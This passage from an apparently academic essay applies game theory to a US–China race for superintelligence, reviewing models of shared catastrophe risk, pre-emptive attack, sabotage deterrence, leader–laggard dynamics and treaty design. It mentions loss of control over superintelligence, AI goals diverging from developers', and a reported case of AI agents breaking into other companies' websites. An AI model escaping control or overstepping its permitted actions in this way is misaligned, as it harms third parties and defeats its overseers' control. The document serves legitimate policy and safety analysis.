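Restraint can also reduce the danger if it means building carefully rather than stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the danger as depending on whether the winner raced or paused, and one possible result is a "Safe Harmony" in which both states find it rational to pause. To see how this can happen in the running example, suppose a careful developer is perfectly safe and still beats a racing rival 30 percent of the time. A state that is careful while its rival races then gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−2.20) = −1.24, which is better than the −1.35 it would get by racing too. Models in which a restrained state never wins leave out this benefit.

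Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect for three competing American laboratories. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and each contributes a third of the danger. When a laboratory considers speeding up, it counts the whole benefit of arriving earlier and its better chance at the prize, but only its own third of the added danger. The figures below are the chances of catastrophe during the period in which AI goes from automating its own engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

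| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 75% |
| Each counts in full the danger that its own research adds | 33% |
| Arriving first no longer helps to win the prize | 12% |
| One common rule on speed binds all three | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, or 69 under the common rule. The 75 percent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the differences between the rows are informative. The second row shows roughly what would happen if a laboratory could no longer pass two thirds of its own danger on to the others. That change removes a good deal of the risk, and the contest for the prize accounts for most of the remainder. Gan also finds that a single laboratory adopting the common pace achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals keep adding their own danger.

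### When the danger strikes only the winner

If a catastrophe ruins only the state that wins the race, a state that holds back is safe from it. S is then −(1 − q)V: the state loses to its rival unless the rival ruins itself, in which case nothing changes for the state that held back. If both race, each has an even chance of being the winner and therefore bears half the risk, so P is −qK/2. Restraint is the better reply to a racing rival when

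q > 2V / (2V + K)

In the running example, that is 2/11, or about 18 percent. If one racer is enough to create a danger that everyone shares, the same thing happens only when q reaches 100 percent.

| | Shared, one racer is enough (15%) | Shared, a second racer adds 10 points (15%, then 25%) | Only the winner is hit (15%) | Only the winner is hit (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
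| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | −1.35 | −2.25 | −0.68 | −0.90 |
| S | −2.20 | −2.20 | −0.85 | −0.80 |
| Game | stag hunt | harmony | stag hunt | harmony |

An accident could also hit a state that was racing and losing, for example during a hasty training run. If each racing state has its own 15 percent risk of an accident, and an accident puts that state out of the race, P falls to −1.22 while S stays at −0.85. Restraint is then the best reply to a racing rival once the risk reaches about 11 percent, so the game is a stag hunt only over a very narrow range of risk.

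The assumption that an accident harms only the developer doesn't fit superintelligence well, but it is convenient for laboratory games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), both companies in a simulated race build up risk by developing unsafely, but only the winner, or tied winners, then face a possible setback.

### Where two earlier models put the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016, models a race in which an AI disaster harms every team. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 −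 e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than letting another team win is worth e times the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the danger if the team wins, which happens one time in n with n teams. The expected gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

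With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It rises to 80 percent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams if e is only 0.5. If the two teams with e = 1 learn their own skill, or everybody's, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent. K does not cancel here, even though everyone suffers the disaster, because the danger depends on the winner's own precautions. Each team still discounts that danger, since it considers its own carelessness only in the cases where it wins.

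These results depend heavily on how bad a disaster is compared with defeat. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, the running example has a win at 1, a defeat at 0.8 and a disaster at 0, so e is only 0.2. Two such teams take full precautions unless μ is below 0.4, that is, unless skill matters much less than haste.

Six years later, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assumed in *To regulate or not* that an accident harms only the careless player, because the threat is greater for whoever creates the system. Players in a race of many rounds either follow safety precautions or skip them and move faster. A player that skips them may suffer a setback that wipes out all its gains, while its careful rival loses nothing. The players in the simulation then copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff.

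In a short race dominated by the final prize, with unsafe players moving 1.5 times as fast, everybody does better if everybody is careful once the probability of a setback is above 33 percent, but careful play spreads only above 78 percent. The payoffs imply a deadlock below 33 percent, a prisoner's dilemma between 33 and 67 percent, and a stag hunt above 67 percent. Although the risk is private, the game never becomes harmony, because a setback can only take a player back to zero. A careful player facing a careless one has lost the prize and has almost nothing, so the careless choice always gives at least as high a payoff. In the terms used here, K is zero.

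Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the setback hits the careful player too. In short races this changed little, again because that player had little left to lose. In long races, where the income from each round outweighs the final prize, it made careless play more common, since being careful no longer protected a player's income. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, several of them from the same group, studied races on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) and kept the setback limited to the careless player.

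### Which real dangers are shared

Loss of control over a superintelligence is the clearest shared danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls it "non-excludable", meaning that no state could escape the harm, whoever develops the system first. The paper argues that even a modest probability of such a loss would make the race irrational for all participants. The states would all be better off without the race, but it does not follow that racing is irrational for one state whose rival will race regardless.

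Less complete failures may stop short of that. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people are spread across the globe and live in very different circumstances, so an extreme disaster does not automatically become extinction. They ask for separate arguments for the first failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it and the failure to recover. A system that escaped control could do enormous damage in one country before somebody stopped it, and that country might not be the one that built it. When OpenAI's agents broke into websites in July 2026, the victims were other companies.

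Misuse by third parties, such as terrorists or criminals, harms whomever they choose to attack. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this kind of harm may begin with a system that works as intended and need not be very autonomous. If the weapon is a pathogen, the harm is hard to contain. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier model of technology races, uses biological weapons as its example of a danger built into development itself, because an accidental release can affect many people who had no part in the work. A state that holds back keeps its own models out of attackers' reach, but this protects it very little if its rival's models are just as capable and no better guarded. In that case, the danger is close to one that a single racer can create alone.

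A domestic cyber or infrastructure accident comes closest to a risk borne only by the developing state. One of Tan's examples of a limited disaster is a model that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, which would hurt mainly the country that installed it. Another is a trading system that sets off a worldwide financial collapse, which would hurt other countries too. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures could become correlated where essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure.

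Dangers that fall only on the developing state are mostly the smaller ones. If an accident at home is half as bad for the state as victory is good (K = 0.5), the crossover risk is 67 percent, and restraint is the best reply to a racing rival only when the risk exceeds 80 percent. Loss of control is bad enough to deter a government, but it is also the danger a state would do least to prevent by holding back alone.

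Tan suggests deliberately making some of the shared danger private. A developer would deposit a large sum before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be 2K to match the harm to both states, and concedes that nobody could deposit that much. He thinks smaller deposits would still deter unsafe deployment, particularly where the possible disaster is survivable. This seems workable for companies, but states face a further obstacle because somebody has to hold the deposit, and there is no authority above the United States and China that could refuse to return it.

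A state that holds back protects itself only from the risk it would have added. A government told of a 15 percent risk of catastrophe can work out whether a treaty would be worth keeping, but not whether to stop alone. For that, it needs to know how much lower the risk would be with one state racing instead of two, which the surveys of AI researchers discussed above did not cover.

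## Attack by rivals and concentration of power as costs to the racing state

Racing can harm a state even if it never loses control of its AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a rival may attack the state before it finishes, and that the few people who control the finished system may take over the state. The title refers to calls for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme for AGI.

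### The Manhattan Trap, premise by premise

Katzke and Futerman ask what else would be true if their opponents' case for racing were sound. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, or on whether superintelligence will be as powerful as advocates of racing expect.

That case needs two premises. One is that the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy. The other premise is that governments know this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

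If China's leaders believe that an American project will soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they have to act before it succeeds, because afterwards they could not. A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might expect the conflict to stay limited if they attacked data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or a small nuclear weapon. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. China could also steal the research and keep pace, which would erase the American lead. Good security makes theft harder, but a rival that cannot steal from the project has more reason to bomb it, and gathering the work in a few guarded places makes it easier to hit.

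The same premises raise the danger of losing control. A system that can overwhelm a superpower's armed forces can also overwhelm those of the state that built it. It could hold a decisive lead over every other advanced AI system only if capabilities improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. A high V therefore comes with a high K and a high q. An advocate of racing who assumes an overwhelming prize cannot also use a risk estimate that assumes slow and manageable progress.

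Even if the state escapes both dangers, whoever controls the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country as over China. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, warns that even well-meaning controllers could lose the system to a corrupt official, a coup or a hacker. A race also requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight. Concentrating power in this way would defeat the purpose for a country that races to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rule.

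Katzke and Futerman treat the three dangers as successive barriers and put no numbers on them. If a state had an 80 percent chance of getting past each one, for example, it would get past all three only about half the time.

They conclude that the race is a stag hunt. This conclusion depends more than they acknowledge on their second premise, that states are defensive and want security rather than dominance for its own sake. A defensive state badly wants not to lose, but it gains very little by beating a rival that is not racing. Its V is close to 0, so its crossover risk is too, and almost any danger is enough to make the race a stag hunt. The three dangers have to be large to hold back a state that does want to dominate. Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests that his government's V is not 0.

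Even a defensive state can end up racing out of fear. In one example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it chooses to build.

### Where each step can fail

A rival that does not understand what superintelligence could do will not attack to prevent another state from building it. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state with unaware rivals has no reason to race. That is true of a state that races out of fear, but a state that races to win has its best opportunity while its rivals are unaware.

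A government can also know enough about AI to subsidise chips but too little to risk a war over it. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, in their October 2026 paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until someone builds it. They find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over outwardly harmless activity. In August 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, was still examining whether China is pursuing AGI at all or mainly wants useful, less capable systems. Rendall and colleagues note that the same complacency leads a government to underestimate the danger of losing control, which gives it less reason to refrain from racing as well as less reason to attack a racer.

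An attack would be expected mainly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in power, and governments might do so again. Taiwan adds to the risk because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

Secrecy could also prevent an attack. Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would work, since a rival can watch power consumption, construction, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. But a rival can detect a data centre more easily than it can determine its purpose. Companies run most frontier programmes, and a company training its next commercial model may look much like one about to build something decisive. Katzke and Futerman expect the difference to be visible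 because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, but they concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with far fewer chips.

A rival might also refrain from attacking because it expects to win. It can expect that only if the race is close, and a close race leaves no room for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety, but a larger lead gives China more reason to attack.

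These dangers would be smaller if a lead in AGI gave only a gradual advantage. RAND researchers distinguish two views of an early lead. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead wears away, and in the other, the leader entrenches its position permanently. If leads wear away, the prize is smaller, rivals have little reason to bomb a data centre, and developers have more time to learn how to control their systems. Because both the temptation to race and the danger of racing shrink, a slow transition does not by itself show whether states are in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma.

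The argument about power at home applies less widely, because it depends on who decides. In the running example at a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, if victory has a 30 percent chance of ending in a seizure of power that the government considers as bad as defeat, the value of winning falls from 1 to 0.4. T then falls from 0.50 to −0.07, which is enough for a stag hunt. If the decision instead rests with a ruler who expects to seize power himself, and this doubles the value of winning, T rises from 0.50 to 1.45 and the crossover risk rises from 10 to 18 percent. An autocrat also has fewer checks and balances to lose, though he should worry about the people who operate the AI. Concentration of power could therefore put a democracy in a stag hunt while its autocratic rival stays in a prisoner's dilemma, and then both would race.

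### Sabotage as a threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the danger of attack as a source of stability. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state bids for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly spoiling training runs and in the extreme by destroying data centres. They have a motive to do so because a superintelligence threatens them whether its developer keeps control of it or loses control.

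The threat of sabotage works by lowering T. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent and sabotage succeeds 60 percent of the time. If it succeeds, nobody is ahead and the racer's payoff is −0.5 because of wrecked equipment and wasted effort. If it fails, the racer's payoff is 0.5. T is then 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.10, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any payment or treaty.

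The rival may have reason to carry out its threat. If it stands by, it expects a payoff of −1.40, and sabotage that works 60 percent of the time improves that by 0.84 on average. If a nuclear war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, at −9, the rival should be willing to accept about a 9 percent chance of starting one. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 15 percent, it should accept about 15 percent. The threat may well be credible to a racer who thinks it through, but if the racer miscalculates, both sides face a considerable chance of nuclear war.

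Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat of sabotage is not credible because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. If sabotage works only 10 percent of the time, T is still 0.40, so the deterrent changes little.

Another weakness of the Cold War comparison is that an AI programme may not survive a surprise attack, whereas the nuclear peace described in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* depends on weapons that do. If one strike can cripple a programme, the side that strikes first in a close race also takes the lead. The victim would still have its nuclear missiles, but it would have to decide whether the loss of a data centre justified using them.

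### Sabotage as the normal state of affairs

Root (2026) reaches a gloomier result in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China in a series of increasingly complex games. In the first, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

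Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will deter both sides from racing, so that neither has to carry it out, but in Root's first game both sides sabotage each other. The outcome depends on whether restraint protects a state from sabotage. In the next table, the risk of catastrophe is again 5 percent, and sabotage lowers its target's payoff by 0.60, the same amount by which it lowered T above. For simplicity, the saboteur gains nothing.

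| | No sabotage | Only racers suffer sabotage | Every state suffers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| R (both restrain) | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| P (both race) | −0.45 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| S (restrains alone) | −1.40 | −1.40 | −2.00 |
| Game | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt | prisoner's dilemma |

If rivals will sabotage a state whether or not it races, the sabotage lowers its payoffs without reducing its incentive to race. Deterrence therefore requires intelligence services that can tell a restrained rival from a racing one, and governments that leave the restrained one alone. The second condition may be harder to meet, because weakening a competitor is useful even when it is not racing.

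Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce), followed by repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, since game theorists usually expect repetition to help cooperation by letting players punish a cheat in a later round. One possible explanation is that a wonder weapon could leave the victim unable to retaliate.

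Only Root's last extension offers a way out. In it, existential and systemic risks accumulate from misuse, from AI systems whose goals diverge from their developers', and from the spread of dangerous capabilities. Root finds that these growing risks could make the two countries willing to cooperate on non-proliferation. This agrees with the crossover formula, in which danger to the racer itself removes the temptation to race. Threats from a rival can do the same, but in Root's models the rival's hostile options mostly make matters worse.

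### War that nobody planned

Rendall and colleagues' triple-risk paper lists slightly different risks from *The Manhattan Trap*, namely losing the race, triggering a war and losing control. It mentions home-grown dictators only in passing, as an objection to an American monopoly. In its account, a race could lead to war even if no state decides to bomb data centres, because racing speeds up the automation of warfare and leaves less time to think in a crisis. A state that is falling behind might even let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. AI is also hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two states could go to war with each expecting to win. One of them might not know, for example, that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

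The political scientist James Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack.

A nuclear war would ruin both countries, so it enters the calculation like any other shared catastrophe. If a race brings a 5 percent chance of losing control and a further 6 percent chance of an equally terrible war, the 11 percent total exceeds the crossover in the running example, and a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The added risk also lowers P and S, so the outcome is worse if trust fails. On balance, these costs move states toward a stag hunt, provided their governments recognise them. A government that sees the rival's hostility but not the danger in its own programme will treat the same facts as a reason to race faster.

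Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues instead that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable, in her essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. One reason for this hope is that AGI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead to miscalculation. But that benefit would come only once the technology worked and both governments trusted its advice, and Katzke and Futerman are worried about the period before then.

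Rendall and colleagues recommend research on controlling AI, which a country can begin alone and then share with its rivals, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They do not discuss how sharing could also change the game. In the running example, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 percent would make a mutual race less harmful but would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The research is still worth sharing because it helps most if the race happens anyway, but it does not replace an agreement.

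Another option is to make losing the race less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to invest in resilience and in ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than aim at winning or restrict the pace. If both sides did this, the winner could take less from the loser, which would lower the crossover risk. Each state would also have less to fear from a rival's project, and so less reason to bomb it.

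## States that lead, states that trail and states that cannot win

In most of the calculations so far, two racing states have an even chance of coming first. Real rivals are rarely evenly matched, and a state's position changes how much it can gain from moving faster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Edward Roussel and six colleagues published in May 2026, models a race between a leader and a laggard. In this model, the two can be playing different games at the same time.

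### A race between unequal states

Each state either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states, but there is no such risk if the winner paused. One state eventually builds superintelligence even if both pause, and each state's odds of being first are then the same as in a mutual race. The "moratorium" in the paper's subtitle is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

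Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. With W = 1, the loser gets nothing. The running example corresponds to C = 4 on this scale, because victory there is 2 better than defeat and catastrophe is 8 worse than defeat.

The capability gap Δ combines computing power, research progress and economic size. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

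P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ stands for technological uncertainty. At a gap of 0 this is 50 percent. At a gap of 0.2 with σ = 0.1, it is 88 percent. A state that races against a paused rival gets the equivalent of 0.15 extra capability. Two level states then have odds of 82 to 18 in favour of the one that races.

If two states are at parity and one pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Racing therefore accounts for 39 percent of that state's victories, each worth W. But every victory now also carries a 15 percent chance that the payoff falls from 1 to −C. The state does better to pause when 0.15 × (1 + C) is at least 0.39W. If W = 1, C must be at least 1.59.

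If the rival is racing, pausing is harder to justify. The state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent, and it needs C to be at least 8.86 before it would accept that. In general, with B = 0.15/σ and p for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the two thresholds are

pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1

pause even if the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1

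Both rise with p. A state has little to gain by racing if it is almost sure to win anyway, and a great deal to gain if it is almost sure to lose.

Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" after the outcomes that follow. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. At parity there is no leader, so only three of them are possible, and the level of C decides between them:

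| At parity | W = 1, σ = 0.1 | W = 1, σ = 0.2 | W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption below | 1.59 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Trust between | 1.59 and 8.86 | 0.76 and 2.16 | 0.81 and 5.91 |
| Safe Harmony above | 8.86 | 2.16 | 5.91 |

The running example, at C = 4, falls in Trust when uncertainty is 0.1 and in Safe Harmony when it is 0.2.

Uncertainty matters this much because it reduces the advantage of speed. At σ = 0.2, a state that races against an equal rival that has paused wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82. At σ = 0.5, both states would pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reached a similar result by relaxing Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the most capable team always wins. When luck matters enough, even rivals who know they are close take full precautions, because a small edge isn't worth the risk of an accident.

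Somebody always wins in the paper's formulas, so σ measures how little a lead affects who wins, although the paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible could be in a different position, since it might see no reason to race or to sign a treaty.

The 15 percent figure also sets both the danger of racing and the size of the boost that racing gives, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. If the figure were 5 percent, the thresholds at parity would be 2.93 and 5.16 instead of 1.59 and 8.86 (with W = 1 and σ = 0.1). The lower danger makes pausing less attractive against a paused rival, as one would expect. It also makes pausing more attractive against a racing rival, but only because the boost shrinks too.

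### When the leader pauses and the laggard does not

Now let the leader be 0.2 ahead, with C = 2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | The laggard pauses | The laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| The leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, so it is in a harmony game. The laggard does better by racing whatever the leader does, even though it would much prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. In the stable outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent, and the whole world faces a nearly 6 percent risk of catastrophe.

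Assurance does not help here, because the laggard already knows that the leader has paused, and that pause is what makes racing attractive. But racing raises the laggard's payoff by only 0.09 of the value of a safe win (from 0.12 to 0.21), while it lowers the leader's by 0.37. The leader could pay the laggard 0.09 to stop and still be 0.28 better off than if the laggard raced.

At the same gap, the leader also races if C is below 1.35, but for a different reason from the laggard. The leader is then in a stag hunt and would pause if the laggard did. Trying to build the leader's trust would be a mistake, because the leader is right to distrust the laggard. The laggard's payoffs need to change instead. Above C = 3.56, the laggard pauses too, and no payment is needed.

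A moderate lead can be safer than either parity or a very large lead. With C = 4, the states face a trust problem when the gap is no more than 0.11. Between 0.11 and 0.33, the leader pauses regardless and the laggard pauses too. Beyond 0.33, the laggard has so little to lose that it races.

Subversion may partly result from the all-or-nothing choice. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams can choose any level of safety. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the top team's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to full safety. At that level, the second team does not benefit from cutting its own precautions to catch up. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a later model could add a middle option of more safety without a halt.

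Whether a leader gains by slowing down also depends on what the laggard does after it catches up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research. If both firms then keep to that speed, the leader does better than it would by racing. If the laggard keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 for racing from the start, because the short safe period is worth slightly less than the lead it gave up.

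Δ has no units, so nobody can read the real gap between the United States and China off a chart. *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. That looks like near parity, where the problem is trust if C is high enough and pre-emption if it is not. But private investment in the United States was also 23 times as high, and the Noahpinion blog points to the country's lead in computing power and revenue. If these advantages decide who reaches superintelligence first, the gap could be large enough for Subversion.

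Noahpinion adds that China would be much more likely to cooperate on safety if American capabilities were comfortably ahead. The formulas give the opposite result for most leads. At σ = 0.1, the C at which a laggard will join a pause rises from 1.59 at parity to 3.56 at a gap of 0.2, because a pause that preserves each state's odds offers less to a state with poorer odds. The blog's claim makes more sense if the treaty gives the laggard something better than its present odds.

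### Who pays whom

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach nearly the opposite of the conclusion that a leader should pay a laggard. They study a proposed kind of AI chip with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip has been doing or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they ask whether states would join, and stay in, a treaty that relied on such chips.

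Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each state, and winning the race is worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state that breaks the treaty has a probability w of winning the race that follows, so breaking it does not pay as long as

U × (1 − q) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. With those values, a state would be tempted to cheat only if it were at least 74 percent sure of winning. They think fast detection would keep a cheating state's chance of winning well below that.

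Joining is the same decision, except that one state may already be far ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join. At their suggested values it would narrowly decline, because it expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 outside the treaty and 1 inside. It would join if the risk were above about 17 percent instead of 10. Otherwise, they say, the trailing state could offer concessions. That state expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 outside the treaty and 1 inside, so it could make up the leader's 0.08 shortfall and still be far better off.

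So the leader gives something up in one model and the laggard does in the other. The models differ in two ways that might explain this. Roussel's mutual pause leaves the leader with its 88 percent chance of winning, while Aarne and Petrie's treaty is worth the same to both states, so the leader gives up its advantage by signing. Aarne and Petrie also treat defeat as equal to catastrophe. They admit this is unrealistic, since a state would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI.

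Only the treaty's terms change which state pays the other. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and C = 2, the leader would get 0.53 by racing while the laggard paused, and the laggard would get 0.21 by racing while the leader paused. A treaty has to give each state at least that much. The next table shows two treaties that divide the value of a safe win (1 in total) between the two states.

| | Leader gets | Laggard gets | Who is short |
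|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to remove the temptation | 0.53 | 0.21 | |
| Treaty that keeps the present odds | 0.88 | 0.12 | laggard, by 0.09 |
| Treaty that makes the states equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | leader, by 0.03 |

Whether a deal is possible depends on how bad catastrophe is. If C were 0, so that catastrophe was no worse than defeat, the leader would need 0.83 and the laggard 0.32. The sum, 1.15, is more than the treaty provides, so no division would satisfy both without an outside penalty for racing. The treaty can provide enough for both once C is above about 0.7.

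A real treaty would probably fall between these two. If it capped the capability of everybody's models, the laggard could catch up to the cap, and the leader would have reason to ask for something in return. If it froze the number of chips, the state with more of them would keep its lead. Salib's prediction that China will not accept a permanent second place applies to treaties like the chip freeze. It is compatible with Noahpinion's view that a trailing China would be more eager to cooperate, as long as the terms are closer to equal.

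The leader could also offer a share of what it wins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise, before anybody knows who will win, to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It argues that both would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of it. In Roussel's model, a promise like this lowers W. With a gap of 0.2 and C = 2, the laggard would pause without any other compensation if it expected the loser to keep about a third of the value of a safe win. But the winner would have no reason to keep the promise once it had superintelligence, so a sensible laggard would want something it could receive now and keep.

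### More than two racers

In the running example at a 15 percent risk, restraint is the better choice for a state only if it thinks its rival is at least 63 percent likely to restrain itself. The section on trust and verification derives this threshold, called the critical belief. If there are several rivals, one racer spoils restraint for everybody, and each rival restrains independently with probability 0.9, the chance that they all restrain is about 66 percent with four rivals and 59 percent with five, which is below the threshold.

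| Rivals | Chance that all restrain | Reliability each rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 63% |
| 2 | 81% | 79% |
| 4 | 66% | 89% |
| 5 | 59% | 91% |
| 10 | 35% | 95% |

Restraint is still the better choice with four rivals but not with five, even though no state has become less trustworthy. The others' best choice changes once they count the fifth state as a rival, even if it does nothing.

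Assuming that the rivals decide independently can be too pessimistic. If all of them would keep or abandon the treaty for the same reason, such as whether the two largest powers were keeping it, the chance that all of them comply stays near 90 percent however many there are. But the assumption is also too optimistic, because each rival is also judging whether the others will comply. A state that would prefer restraint may race because it doubts a third state, like the hunter in Jervis's account who doubts another hunter. Laboratory versions of the many-player stag hunt support this. Pairs of players usually settle on the good outcome, while groups of 14 to 16 quickly sink to the worst one. Experimenters have got large groups to cooperate by starting with a small group and adding newcomers who could see its record.

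If each of five rivals is 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that none races is 59 percent, but the chance that at most one does is 92 percent. A coalition that could reliably shut down one rogue programme would therefore raise its members' confidence well above the critical belief.

More competitors usually mean more danger even without a treaty, though the model by Armstrong and colleagues has an exception. Suppose each team knows only its own skill and enmity is 0.5. If skill matters about as much as haste (μ = 1), going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent. If skill matters four times as much, the same change lowers the chance slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only unskilled teams cut corners in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. Armstrong and colleagues still generally advise encouraging teams to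 merge.

Extra racers would be more dangerous if the losers could also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losing side contribute to the overall risk, weaker teams become more careful, because their own carelessness now matters even if they lose. But every team also has more reason to rely on the others' care, and this effect is stronger, so the total danger rises. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that policymakers in this case should turn their attention from weak developers to strong ones, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. This is a second reason why the state that is ahead might receive help.

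### States with no chance of winning

Chatham House, a London think tank, uses the term "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but want to influence how it develops. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* lists Europe and Japan among those at high risk of falling irretrievably behind. A country in this position gains nothing by racing but is still exposed to the dangers of the race.

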